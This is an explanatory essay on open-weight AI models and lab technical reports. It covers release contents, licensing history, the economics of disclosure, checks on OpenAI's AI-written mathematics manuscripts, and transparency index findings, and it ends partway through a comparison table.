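# Open-weight models and public technical reports from AI laboratories: what they tell outsiders and how far they can be trusted

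## What an open release contains

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Its developer posts the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does, on a public site such as Hugging Face. The developer usually also publishes a technical report, its own account of how it built the model and how the model scored on tests. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China and Mistral in France release language models in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable models closed, so outsiders can use them through an app or a paid interface but cannot download them. Outsiders can therefore learn far more about how an open-weight model works and whether its developer's claims are true, though how much more depends on what the developer has published.

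### Weights, training and tests

A language model is a neural network, which turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. The input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. The weights, or parameters, are the multipliers in that series. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, the size given in Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The whole package on Hugging Face is 1.56 terabytes, according to Webster and Xu in *Kimi’s Tightrope*.

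K3 uses about 104 billion of those weights to process each token. Like most large open models, it is a mixture of experts, a network with many parallel blocks that sends each token through only a few of them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) links the popularity of this design in China to American export controls on advanced chips, since the design saves computation in training and in use.

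In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of text. The developer feeds in trillions of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the true next token more probable. The algorithm lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token that actually came next and p is the probability the model gave it. −log p is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the probability falls. Developers report the amount of computing used in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers).

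This stage produces a base model, which does little except continue text. If someone types a question, it may well produce five more questions, because its training data contains lists of questions. Developers can use several methods to turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model. One is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then favours the answers that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human preferences with a program that checks each answer, for instance by comparing a sum with the known solution or running the code the model wrote, and training makes correct answers more likely. This method has been important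 in developing reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

A developer can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek used outputs from its large reasoning model R1 to train smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark can mislead. On Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max, its flagship of November 2026, scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE v1.1, just above the 74.2 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, it scored 48.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.6 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) objects that averages over many tests hide such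 differences. He also points out that almost three quarters of SWE-Bench, a much-cited set of software problems, comes from one project, Django. If the questions or their answers were in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

The score also depends on the harness, meaning the software, prompts and tools used to run the model on the test. Two teams can get different results from identical weights if one allows longer answers or lets the model execute code. Faults in the serving software can also affect results. Lambert mentions odd behaviour in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 that may have come from implementation errors in the company's own paid service rather than from the weights.

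### The parts of a release

Outsiders who have the weights on their own machines can run any test they like, as often as they can afford, without the filters that a developer's service puts around the model. They can also train the model further or study the weights directly. Their copy stays the same, whereas a company can change the model behind a paid service at any time. In *Open technical problems in open-weight AI model risk management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues welcome the opportunities for research and testing, but caution that people can modify such models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. Some developers release the base model alongside the finished one, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 in 2025, so other researchers can attempt the later training from the same starting point.

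K3 needs a server with many graphics processors, so most outsiders will have to rent it from a hosting company. Weights may come well after a model is announced. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* puts the usual wait at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and frequently a hundred days or more for American ones. Until then, outsiders have the developer's scores and perhaps its paid service.

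The technical report covers what outsiders cannot read directly from the weights, such as the order of the training stages or what went wrong during training. Moonshot's 47-page report on K3 describes training techniques, the obstacles the team met and the equipment needed to run the model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Some reports come out after the model. Meinhardt and colleagues counted two days from launch to report for R1, two weeks for Alibaba's Qwen3 and two and a half weeks for Kimi K2. At first, readers can only rely on the developer's word for most of what a report says.

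Inference code loads the weights and produces answers. It shows users how to arrange the weights and format the input. Without it, a tester may run the model incorrectly and blame the model for the result. Moonshot also documented optimised routines for K3 and the libraries that pass data between its experts.

Training code is rarer. It would let others repeat the training, and it contains many small settings that reports tend to leave out. Meinhardt and colleagues say the four Chinese model families they compare have open "code", but they also say that releasing training code is uncommon, so "code" presumably refers mostly to code for running the models.

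Developers withhold the training data more often than any other part of a release. An outsider who had it could search it for benchmark questions, copyrighted books or text written by another company's model, and could try to rebuild the model from scratch. Anyone who repeats the published method without it has to use other data, which makes any difference in the result hard to explain.

The last part of a release is the licence, which sets out what users may lawfully do. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both borrowed from ordinary software, permit nearly everything, including commercial use. Custom licences permit less. All these licences rest on copyright, and RedMonk notes that it is unsettled whether copyright applies to weights at all.

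### From closed service to fully open

Meinhardt and colleagues describe release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone can download. Three positions on it matter most for checking claims. Qwen4-Max is a closed model, which means that Alibaba sells access, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, but does not release the weights. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model. Moonshot has released its weights, a report and code for running it, but has withheld the complete training data and parts of the training process. Olmo, from the American non-profit Ai2, is fully open, so its weights come with the training data and training code. Very few models of any size are fully open.

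A company can release the weights of some models and keep others closed. Less than three weeks after releasing the closed Qwen4-Max, Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller model in the same family, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

The term "open source" blurs these distinctions. In software, it means that anyone can read, change and rebuild the program from its source. Companies, journalists and governments often apply it to models that outsiders could not rebuild because the developers withhold the training data and training code. DeepSeek, for example, describes its approach as "open-source". In Krywko's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay objects to this usage and warns organisations to be careful with models whose origins they cannot fully examine.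 "Open weight" is the accurate term for nearly all models called open source.

### A short history

Researchers used to share weights routinely. AlexNet's creators released the weights of their 2012 image-recognition network, and OpenAI released those of its first GPT in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, citing the risk of spam and offensive output. It released the model nine months later, but it never released the weights of GPT-3.

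With GPT-4, OpenAI also stopped describing how it built its models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers pre-training in one sentence and later training in another. OpenAI cites competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method. The report mainly describes what the model could do, whereas technical reports had until then usually described engineering.

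In the same year Meta released Llama, which made open-weight language models popular, and many Chinese laboratories at first built on it. DeepSeek, a little-known company that had grown out of a hedge fund, published the weights of its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and those of R1 on 20 January 2025. Within days Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost more market value in a single day than any other company in American history, as investors realized how capable DeepSeek's models were and how little it reported spending on computation. Baidu, a Chinese search company whose chief executive had argued for closed models, followed DeepSeek by opening its Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, and OpenAI released an open-weight family, gpt-oss, the same year.

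Meta moved away from open weights in spring 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. In August it promised to release the weights of a smaller version, Muse Glimmer, but RedMonk found in early September that they had not yet appeared. By then almost all of the largest and strongest open-weight models came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai (which makes the GLM models) and MiniMax. Mistral, Nvidia, Google, IBM and the start-up Thinking Machines also publish weights.

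Licence terms were changing too. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million a year from all sources. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), whose title means roughly that open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free, compares several such licences. Alibaba put a similar restriction on its large Qwen3.8-Max but left the 27-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro and raised its peak-hour prices instead. Internal use of K3 remains free, so a university with enough hardware can still test it. Researchers without the hardware depend on hosting companies, which must now negotiate with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds the threshold.

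In November Alibaba decided to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Stan presents this as a break with the past, but by RedMonk's account the Max models before Qwen3.8 were also closed, which makes Qwen3.8 the exception. The timing still suggests a possible link to export policy. In October China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed a ban on exporting AI tools capable of serious cyberattacks, with possible limits on the overseas use of "world-leading" language models, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. In December DeepSeek published its own release conditions, which TechNode summarises in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each new model with existing ones in areas such as cyberattacks and biological risks. If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek will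 publish its weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. If other companies adopt similar rules, outsiders may not be able to download the most capable models.

### Why laboratories publish

Training a large model is expensive, and Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, has said that he would not give one away if he had spent billions building it. Companies that do give their models away have reasons that affect how far to trust what they publish.

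The most obvious motive for an open release is adoption. Alibaba sells cloud computing, Nvidia sells chips and IBM sells consulting, and a popular free model brings each of them customers. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and drew so little interest that the company made the later ones open. A company that wants adoption benefits from high scores on the benchmarks that prospective users compare, and Lambert reports numerous complaints that Alibaba had tuned Qwen3.5 to such tests.

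A lack of hardware also encourages companies to release weights. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it could not serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed, argues that open weights let such a company use computing capacity that others have paid for. This motive seems to give the company little reason to mislead outsiders. It even favours complete and correct inference code, since other firms have to run the model.

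The Chinese government has promoted open-source AI since at least 2017 and presents it abroad as a fairer alternative to American restrictions. Sources disagree about how much it funds this work. RedMonk lists DeepSeek among the companies that the state helps to subsidise, while Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek had succeeded with little or no direct state support. Official enthusiasm also affects news coverage. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, credits Moonshot with raising computing efficiency "by 250 percent". Digital Trends also takes its figure from Moonshot, but gives the efficiency as about 2.5 times the previous model's, which is an increase of 150 percent.

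Researchers at the Chinese laboratories also want their peers' respect, and Meinhardt and colleagues list credibility in the global AI community among the reasons these laboratories release models openly. Openness probably helps with recruitment too, since engineers like to work where others can see what they have done, but there is little direct evidence for this. Reputation gives a better reason than the other motives to describe a method accurately, because other specialists will try the method and talk about it if it fails.

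## How checkability affects the weight of a claim

A laboratory's reputation gives it a reason to be accurate only if outsiders could discover its errors. They can rerun a benchmark on published weights, for example, but they cannot inspect experiments that the laboratory abandoned. A claim that outsiders could easily refute if it were false therefore deserves more belief than one they could not, even before anyone has tried, and readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much more. Economists have also worked out how readers should interpret statements that nobody can check, and silence about facts that a developer could have proved.

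### Bayes' rule with a report and a rerun

Bayes' rule gives the odds on a claim after a new piece of evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 80% of the problems on a test, and a reader starts with even odds that this is true. The numbers here are illustrative. She puts the probability of such a report at 0.9 if the claim is true, since developers rarely withhold a good score, and at 0.3 if it is false, through error or exaggeration. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

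Another group then reruns the test. If the claim is true, the rerun succeeds with probability 0.8, because even a true result can fail to appear in a slightly different harness. If the claim is false, the rerun succeeds with probability 0.1. A success therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 8, raising them to 24 to 1 (96%). A failure has probability 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 2/9, lowering them to 2 to 3 (40%). A failed rerun should make the reader doubt the claim, but it doesn't prove that the developer was wrong.

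A second successful rerun would raise the odds to 192 to 1 (99.5%) if its errors were independent of the first's. But if both reruns use the same test questions, the most likely reason a false claim passed the first may be that the questions were in the model's training data, which would mislead the second group too. If a false claim that passed once has a 0.6 chance of passing again, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.8/0.6 and the odds reach only 32 to 1 (97%). Two groups that test a training method on the same base model have the same problem, since both may see a gain that comes from some peculiarity of that model. A rerun with a new test set or a different base model would add more evidence than another repetition.

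Mathematicians who check proofs with AI have found that several reviews by related tools can miss the same error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that Q. Tang wrote with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro. After the model had repaired an early error, three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify, a tool made for refereeing proofs, then found another error that broke the proof. The three earlier reviews probably added little more evidence than one would have, because ChatGPT and Codex are also OpenAI products.

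### Talk and silence

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied what is now called cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct consequences for the sender and that the receiver cannot verify. In their main example, the sender knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to estimate it correctly, while the sender wants the estimate to be higher than the true number by a fixed amount. If the receiver believed exact figures, the sender would inflate them. The receiver would expect that and subtract something, and the sender would inflate them further.

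Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender can then convey only which of a few ranges contains m. With b = 0.1, there can be at most two ranges, divided at 0.3. Receivers estimate 0.15 when they hear "low" and 0.65 when they hear "high". A sender whose true value is 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so either message suits it equally well. Senders with lower values do better with "low" and those with higher values do better with "high", so receivers can believe the messages. Once b reaches 0.25, the messages carry no information. Claims from a developer that wants to look as good as possible regardless of the truth would be similarly uninformative if nobody could check them.

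If a developer can prove what it knows, buyers should read its silence as the worst possible news. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider sellers who may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can verify whatever they disclose. Suppose that models' scores on a test are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If buyers assumed that a silent developer's model had scored 50, the average, every developer with a higher score would publish. The scores still unpublished would then average 25, so developers with scores above 25 would publish too, and so on until only those with the worst score had nothing to gain by publishing.

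This argument fails if developers have other reasons for secrecy, a case Verrecchia analysed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). If publishing a score harms the developer as much as losing 15 points would, perhaps because competitors learn from it, only developers scoring above 30 will publish. A developer at exactly 30 would get 30 − 15 = 15 by publishing, the same score buyers would assume if it stayed silent. If the harm is equivalent to 50 points or more, nobody publishes and buyers learn nothing from silence. OpenAI gave competition as one reason for withholding GPT-4's size and training method, and if that was the real reason, readers can infer little from the omission. Legal risk has the same effect. A list of training data could help copyright holders sue, and a Chinese laboratory might prefer not to name chips that fall under export controls.

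The argument also fails if readers do not know whether the firm has the information, as Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that half of all developers never ran the test. Developers that scored below about 41 can then withhold their scores, and readers cannot tell them from the developers that have no score. Similarly, a laboratory whose report does not mention contamination may have found some or may never have checked for it.

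### Which test could refute the claim

A technical report contains some claims that an outsider could refute in an afternoon and others that nobody outside the company could ever refute. Readers can separate the two by sorting the claims according to the easiest test that could prove each one wrong.

| Claim | Cheapest test that could refute it | What outsiders need |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, speed, length of input the model can handle | Running the weights | The weights, inference code and enough hardware |
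| Amount of computation used in the final training run | Calculation | The model's size, the amount of training text and the speed of the chips |
| A training method improves reasoning | Retraining, perhaps on a smaller model | A full description of the method, suitable data and a large computing budget |
| Total spending, the contents of unreleased data, the number of abandoned experiments | None | The company's own records |

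A developer's incentive to exaggerate depends on the chance q that someone will expose the exaggeration. If the developer gains G from an exaggerated claim and loses L when outsiders refute it, exaggerating benefits the developer on average only when G is greater than qL. If the loss is five times the gain, exaggerating stops benefiting the developer once q reaches 0.2. Publishing the weights of a popular model brings q close to 1 for claims about its main scores, because many people will run the model within days.

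A reader can take this into account before any of those people report back. In the earlier example, she gave a false claim a 0.3 chance of appearing in a report. If she thinks the risk of exposure cuts this to 0.1, the report alone has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises her belief from 50% to 90%, instead of 75%. The risk of exposure deters only deliberate exaggeration, so she still has to allow for honest mistakes.

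The weights are much less useful for checking the claims lower in the table. Outsiders can work out whether the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible for a model of that size, but the weights contain no record of failed runs or salaries. They may hold traces of the training data, though rarely enough to reconstruct it. A developer could publish accurate scores next to a misleading cost figure with little risk of being caught, so a successful rerun of the benchmarks is only weak evidence that the rest of the report is accurate.

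### Selective reporting

A developer can also mislead readers without publishing a false number, through selective reporting. It runs many tests or experiments and publishes only the favourable ones. If Alibaba had omitted Terminal-Bench, on which Qwen4-Max clearly lost to Claude Opus 5.5, every number left in its charts would still have been true.

Publishing only favorable results can greatly reduce their weight as evidence. Suppose a model beats its rival on each of ten independent tests with probability 0.7 if it is better and 0.5 if the two are equal. If the developer names three tests in advance and the model wins all three, the likelihood ratio is 0.7³/0.5³, or about 2.7. If the developer runs all ten and publishes only three wins, the reader learns only that the model won at least three. The probability of that is about 0.998 for a better model and 0.945 for an equal one, a ratio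 of about 1.06, so the three published wins are almost no evidence that the model is better.

Outsiders who have a model's weights can run tests that the developer's report left out, but they can't do the same for training experiments that it left out. If a laboratory tries 20 useless changes to its method and each has a 5% chance of appearing to help, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to help, and it would take retraining to show that the result was luck.

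The problem mostly disappears when someone else chooses the questions and the developer reports every answer. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by outside mathematicians, and readers could count the failures. That summer, OpenAI published ten mathematical advances of its own choosing and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

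### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Outsiders can check a proof without the weights of the model that wrote it, so a closed developer can publish results that are easier to check than most of what appears in a technical report. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). They include claimed solutions to many famous open problems.

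Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks every step against a small set of logical rules. This takes little computing power. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of the repository's 524 Lean projects, chosen at random and containing about 36,000 theorems, on a MacBook Air. Aryal was measuring the structure of the proofs, which make much less use of repeated steps than human proofs do, but anyone with a laptop could compile the projects to check the proofs.

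Fewer than half of the results have this protection. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the repository puts the share at about 42% of the main results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a figure of 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. The two figures are probably counts of different things, since one problem can have several manuscripts.

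Errors turned up almost at once, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, so anyone who had counted the papers as separate successes would have been wrong about all three because of a single mistake. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

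Accounts differ on who found the errors. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, says outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals. The count of 17 faulty manuscripts out of 722 is a minimum, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest.

OpenAI also took less responsibility for the October manuscripts than for its summer results. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and their Lean proofs. It described the October manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors. The warning was honest, but it means OpenAI loses less if a proof fails, so readers should give the unformalised manuscripts less weight.

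Checking these results by hand is slow. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. By late November nobody had verified the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim had used the result in his work but did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

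Some manuscripts also rest on others that nobody has checked, according to a survey of 38 of the problem families in *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026). There is some encouraging evidence from eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one and that experts confirmed the mistakes, but that the main conclusions survived revision.

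For results with Lean proofs, the weak point is the translation from ordinary mathematics into code. Lean almost never accepts a proof of a false formal statement, so the likelihood ratio for that statement is enormous, but the statement may not mean what the manuscript says. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 published theorems that were translated by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, contributors had made 511 corrections to mistranslations by October 2026.

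The proof can also change in translation to Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model wrote a correct proof with the right factors, which Lean accepted even though the written argument was wrong.

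They found similar mismatches in the proof that OpenAI had published in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m by those of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs derivatives up to order m + 5, and it reaches its bound by a different sum.

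Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers can therefore be much more confident that the theorem is true than that the paper proves it.

An announcement can also overstate what was proved. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another problem with a million-dollar prize. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit calls the announcement extremely misleading. The official description of the prize problem excludes existence in a weak sense unless the solver also establishes further properties, and Woit thinks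 the code shows existence only in that weak sense. If he is right, the announcement overstates the result even if every line of the code is correct.

Lean does not test novelty either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. The keeper of the list replied that the model had only found published solutions he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Two of the most exciting results in the summer release used recent ideas without proper credit, according to experts who spoke to Scientific American. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that readers of the October manuscripts also found results that others had already published.

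A correct proof is still correct if the company leaves out its model's failures, but outsiders need to know about those failures to judge how good the model is. OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems but did not say which ones the model failed to solve. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is not a success rate, because the company published only the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too.

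Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI's own advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind such results. OpenAI did not name the model. It said that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning, but checking the proofs cannot show whether that figure is right.

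## What open and closed developers disclose, and what outsiders learn from it

Outsiders can check only the claims a developer makes, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Researchers who have counted these disclosures find that open-weight developers tend to reveal more about the model and its training, while the big closed developers reveal more about risks, safeguards and use. Almost no developers of either kind describe their training data properly.

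### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The fullest count of what developers disclose comes from an index that academics at Stanford and other American universities have run since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition and the latest on the project's website, graded 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models of May 2025. It therefore doesn't cover Kimi K3 or the other models of 2026.

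Of the 100 questions, which the researchers call indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computation. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its size, test results and risks. The last 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Each adequate disclosure earns one point, and the standard can be demanding. None of the 13 companies earned the point for contamination, which requires a company to report the overlap between its training data and every benchmark on which it publishes a score, and to explain how it measured the overlap.

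Two researchers independently graded each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 grades and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. Seven companies had filled in their own reports. For the other six, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. For each company, on average, the agent missed information that people had found on 8 indicators and found information that people had missed on 13. Both may have missed some disclosures, so a zero for one of these six companies is slightly weaker evidence of secrecy.

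The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Wan and colleagues read this as a decline in transparency, but they had also changed the test, so the fall is a poor measure of how much companies cut back their disclosures. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the revised ones became stricter. Individual cases are clearer, such as that of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025.

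Open developers were more transparent on average than closed ones. Stanford CRFM's summary of its own index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones in all three groups of indicators. The published scores average about 50 for the open developers and 35 for the closed ones. IBM, whose Granite models are open, scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. The three most influential open developers scored much lower. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, and those two and Meta average 30. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which entered closed models, average about 40. Knowing only that a well-known company had released its weights was therefore no reason to expect it to disclose more overall than OpenAI or Anthropic.

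IBM scored all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney scored none, so companies evidently have a good deal of choice in what they disclose. But IBM may have less to lose from disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that the companies thought to use the most computation were the most secretive about it. This fits Verrecchia's argument that some firms stay silent because disclosure would help competitors.

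IBM and Writer were the only companies that disclosed what their models cost. IBM put the cost of Granite 3 8B, a small model, at $10 million. It spent $4 million on data processing, $2 million on searches for good training settings, $2 million on the final pre-training run, and $2 million on later training and the related experiments. An outsider who counted only the final pre-training run would have underestimated the total by a factor of five.

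### DeepSeek's points and zeros

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the grade and the evidence for each indicator. DeepSeek was generous with some facts about R1 and silent on closely related ones:

| Subject | Earned the point | Did not earn the point |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Amount of text; purpose of the synthetic data | Methods of acquiring data; mix of languages and subjects |
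| Computation | Type and number of chips; length of training | Total FLOP; computation spent on experiments; energy |
| Method | Training stages and the aim of each | Training code |
| Model | Size, architecture, weights | Time and computation needed to answer on stated hardware |
| Tests | Scores on named benchmarks | Prompts and code for rerunning them; overlap with training data |
| Money | None | Total cost of building the model |

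DeepSeek scored zero on the indicator for data acquisition, although it had disclosed some of its sources. The company wrote that it had trained V3, the base for R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books, and a policy page mentions licensed data from other firms. The graders withheld the point because DeepSeek had not explained which material it collected itself and which came from existing datasets, or how it acquired all the data it used to turn V3 into R1. It also earned no points on the indicators for naming its main public datasets, its web crawler and its licensed sources. DeepSeek earned two points across the 12 indicators on acquiring data, both for describing text that its own models had generated.

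Some of the other zeros are harsh. DeepSeek got a zero for not stating its FLOP, although the graders acknowledged that outsiders could estimate it from the GPU-hours the company published. It also got a zero for cost, because its dollar figures covered only rented computing time.

Equal weighting is a larger problem for anyone who uses the total to judge what outsiders can learn. DeepSeek earned one point for publishing a configuration file from which an engineer can rebuild R1's architecture, and one point for saying that it trained on its own cluster, though the file is far more useful to another laboratory. The index also awards points for disclosures whether or not they are true. DeepSeek earned two points for describing how it filters personal information and hate speech out of its data, but nobody can verify the filtering without the data.

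### Which chips trained the model

The developer's choice of chips is easier to look for, so Hugging Face could search for it on a much larger scale. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the site's 4,000 most downloaded models as of early May 2026. Their software searched each model's page, its code repository and any linked paper for signs such as CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, or Trainium, Amazon's training chip. They treated a strong sign as conclusive and had a language model judge the weaker ones.

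For more than 40% of the models, the researchers found no sign of the training hardware. Nvidia hardware accounted for 1,581 of the 3,876 models in the final count. Developers probably disclose their hardware less often than these figures suggest, because a mention of CUDA may show only that the code runs on Nvidia chips, as most AI code does. Naming a chip is also less useful than giving the number of chips and the hours as well, as DeepSeek did for V3.

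Closed developers seem to disclose even less. The research institute Epoch AI lists training hardware for 38% of the closed models in its database of notable models, and Ríos and colleagues expect that the developers themselves disclosed it for fewer still. The two samples are very different, though, because one covers popular downloads of every kind and the other covers models that Epoch considered important. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, according to public reports, but neither says which chips trained which model.

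DeepSeek also discloses less than it used to. Press reports say that it trained V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but Ríos and colleagues found no mention of Huawei's chips as training hardware in DeepSeek's model pages or technical reports. Export controls may explain the omission, so readers can infer little from it.

Hardware can also affect test results. Computers round as they add, and different chips add in different orders. If a machine kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Such small differences can change which token a model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Ríos and colleagues cite research that found accuracy varying by up to 9%, partly because of the chips.

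They also cite a more extreme result from Epoch, in which the open model GLM-4.6 scored anywhere from roughly 0% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, depending on which company hosted it. A score near zero suggests that the host cut the answers short or that the scoring program could not read them. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, because even random guessing on the test's four-option questions would score about 25%.

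### A technical report beside a system card

Closed developers usually publish a system card instead of a technical report. It describes a model's tested capabilities, its risks and its safeguards, and generally has little on training. Readers can use the index to compare DeepSeek-R1 with Anthropic's Claude 4 item by item. The grades in the table reflect everything the two companies had published about these models, including the technical reports and the system card.

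| Subject | DeepSeek-R1 (open) | Claude 4 (closed) |
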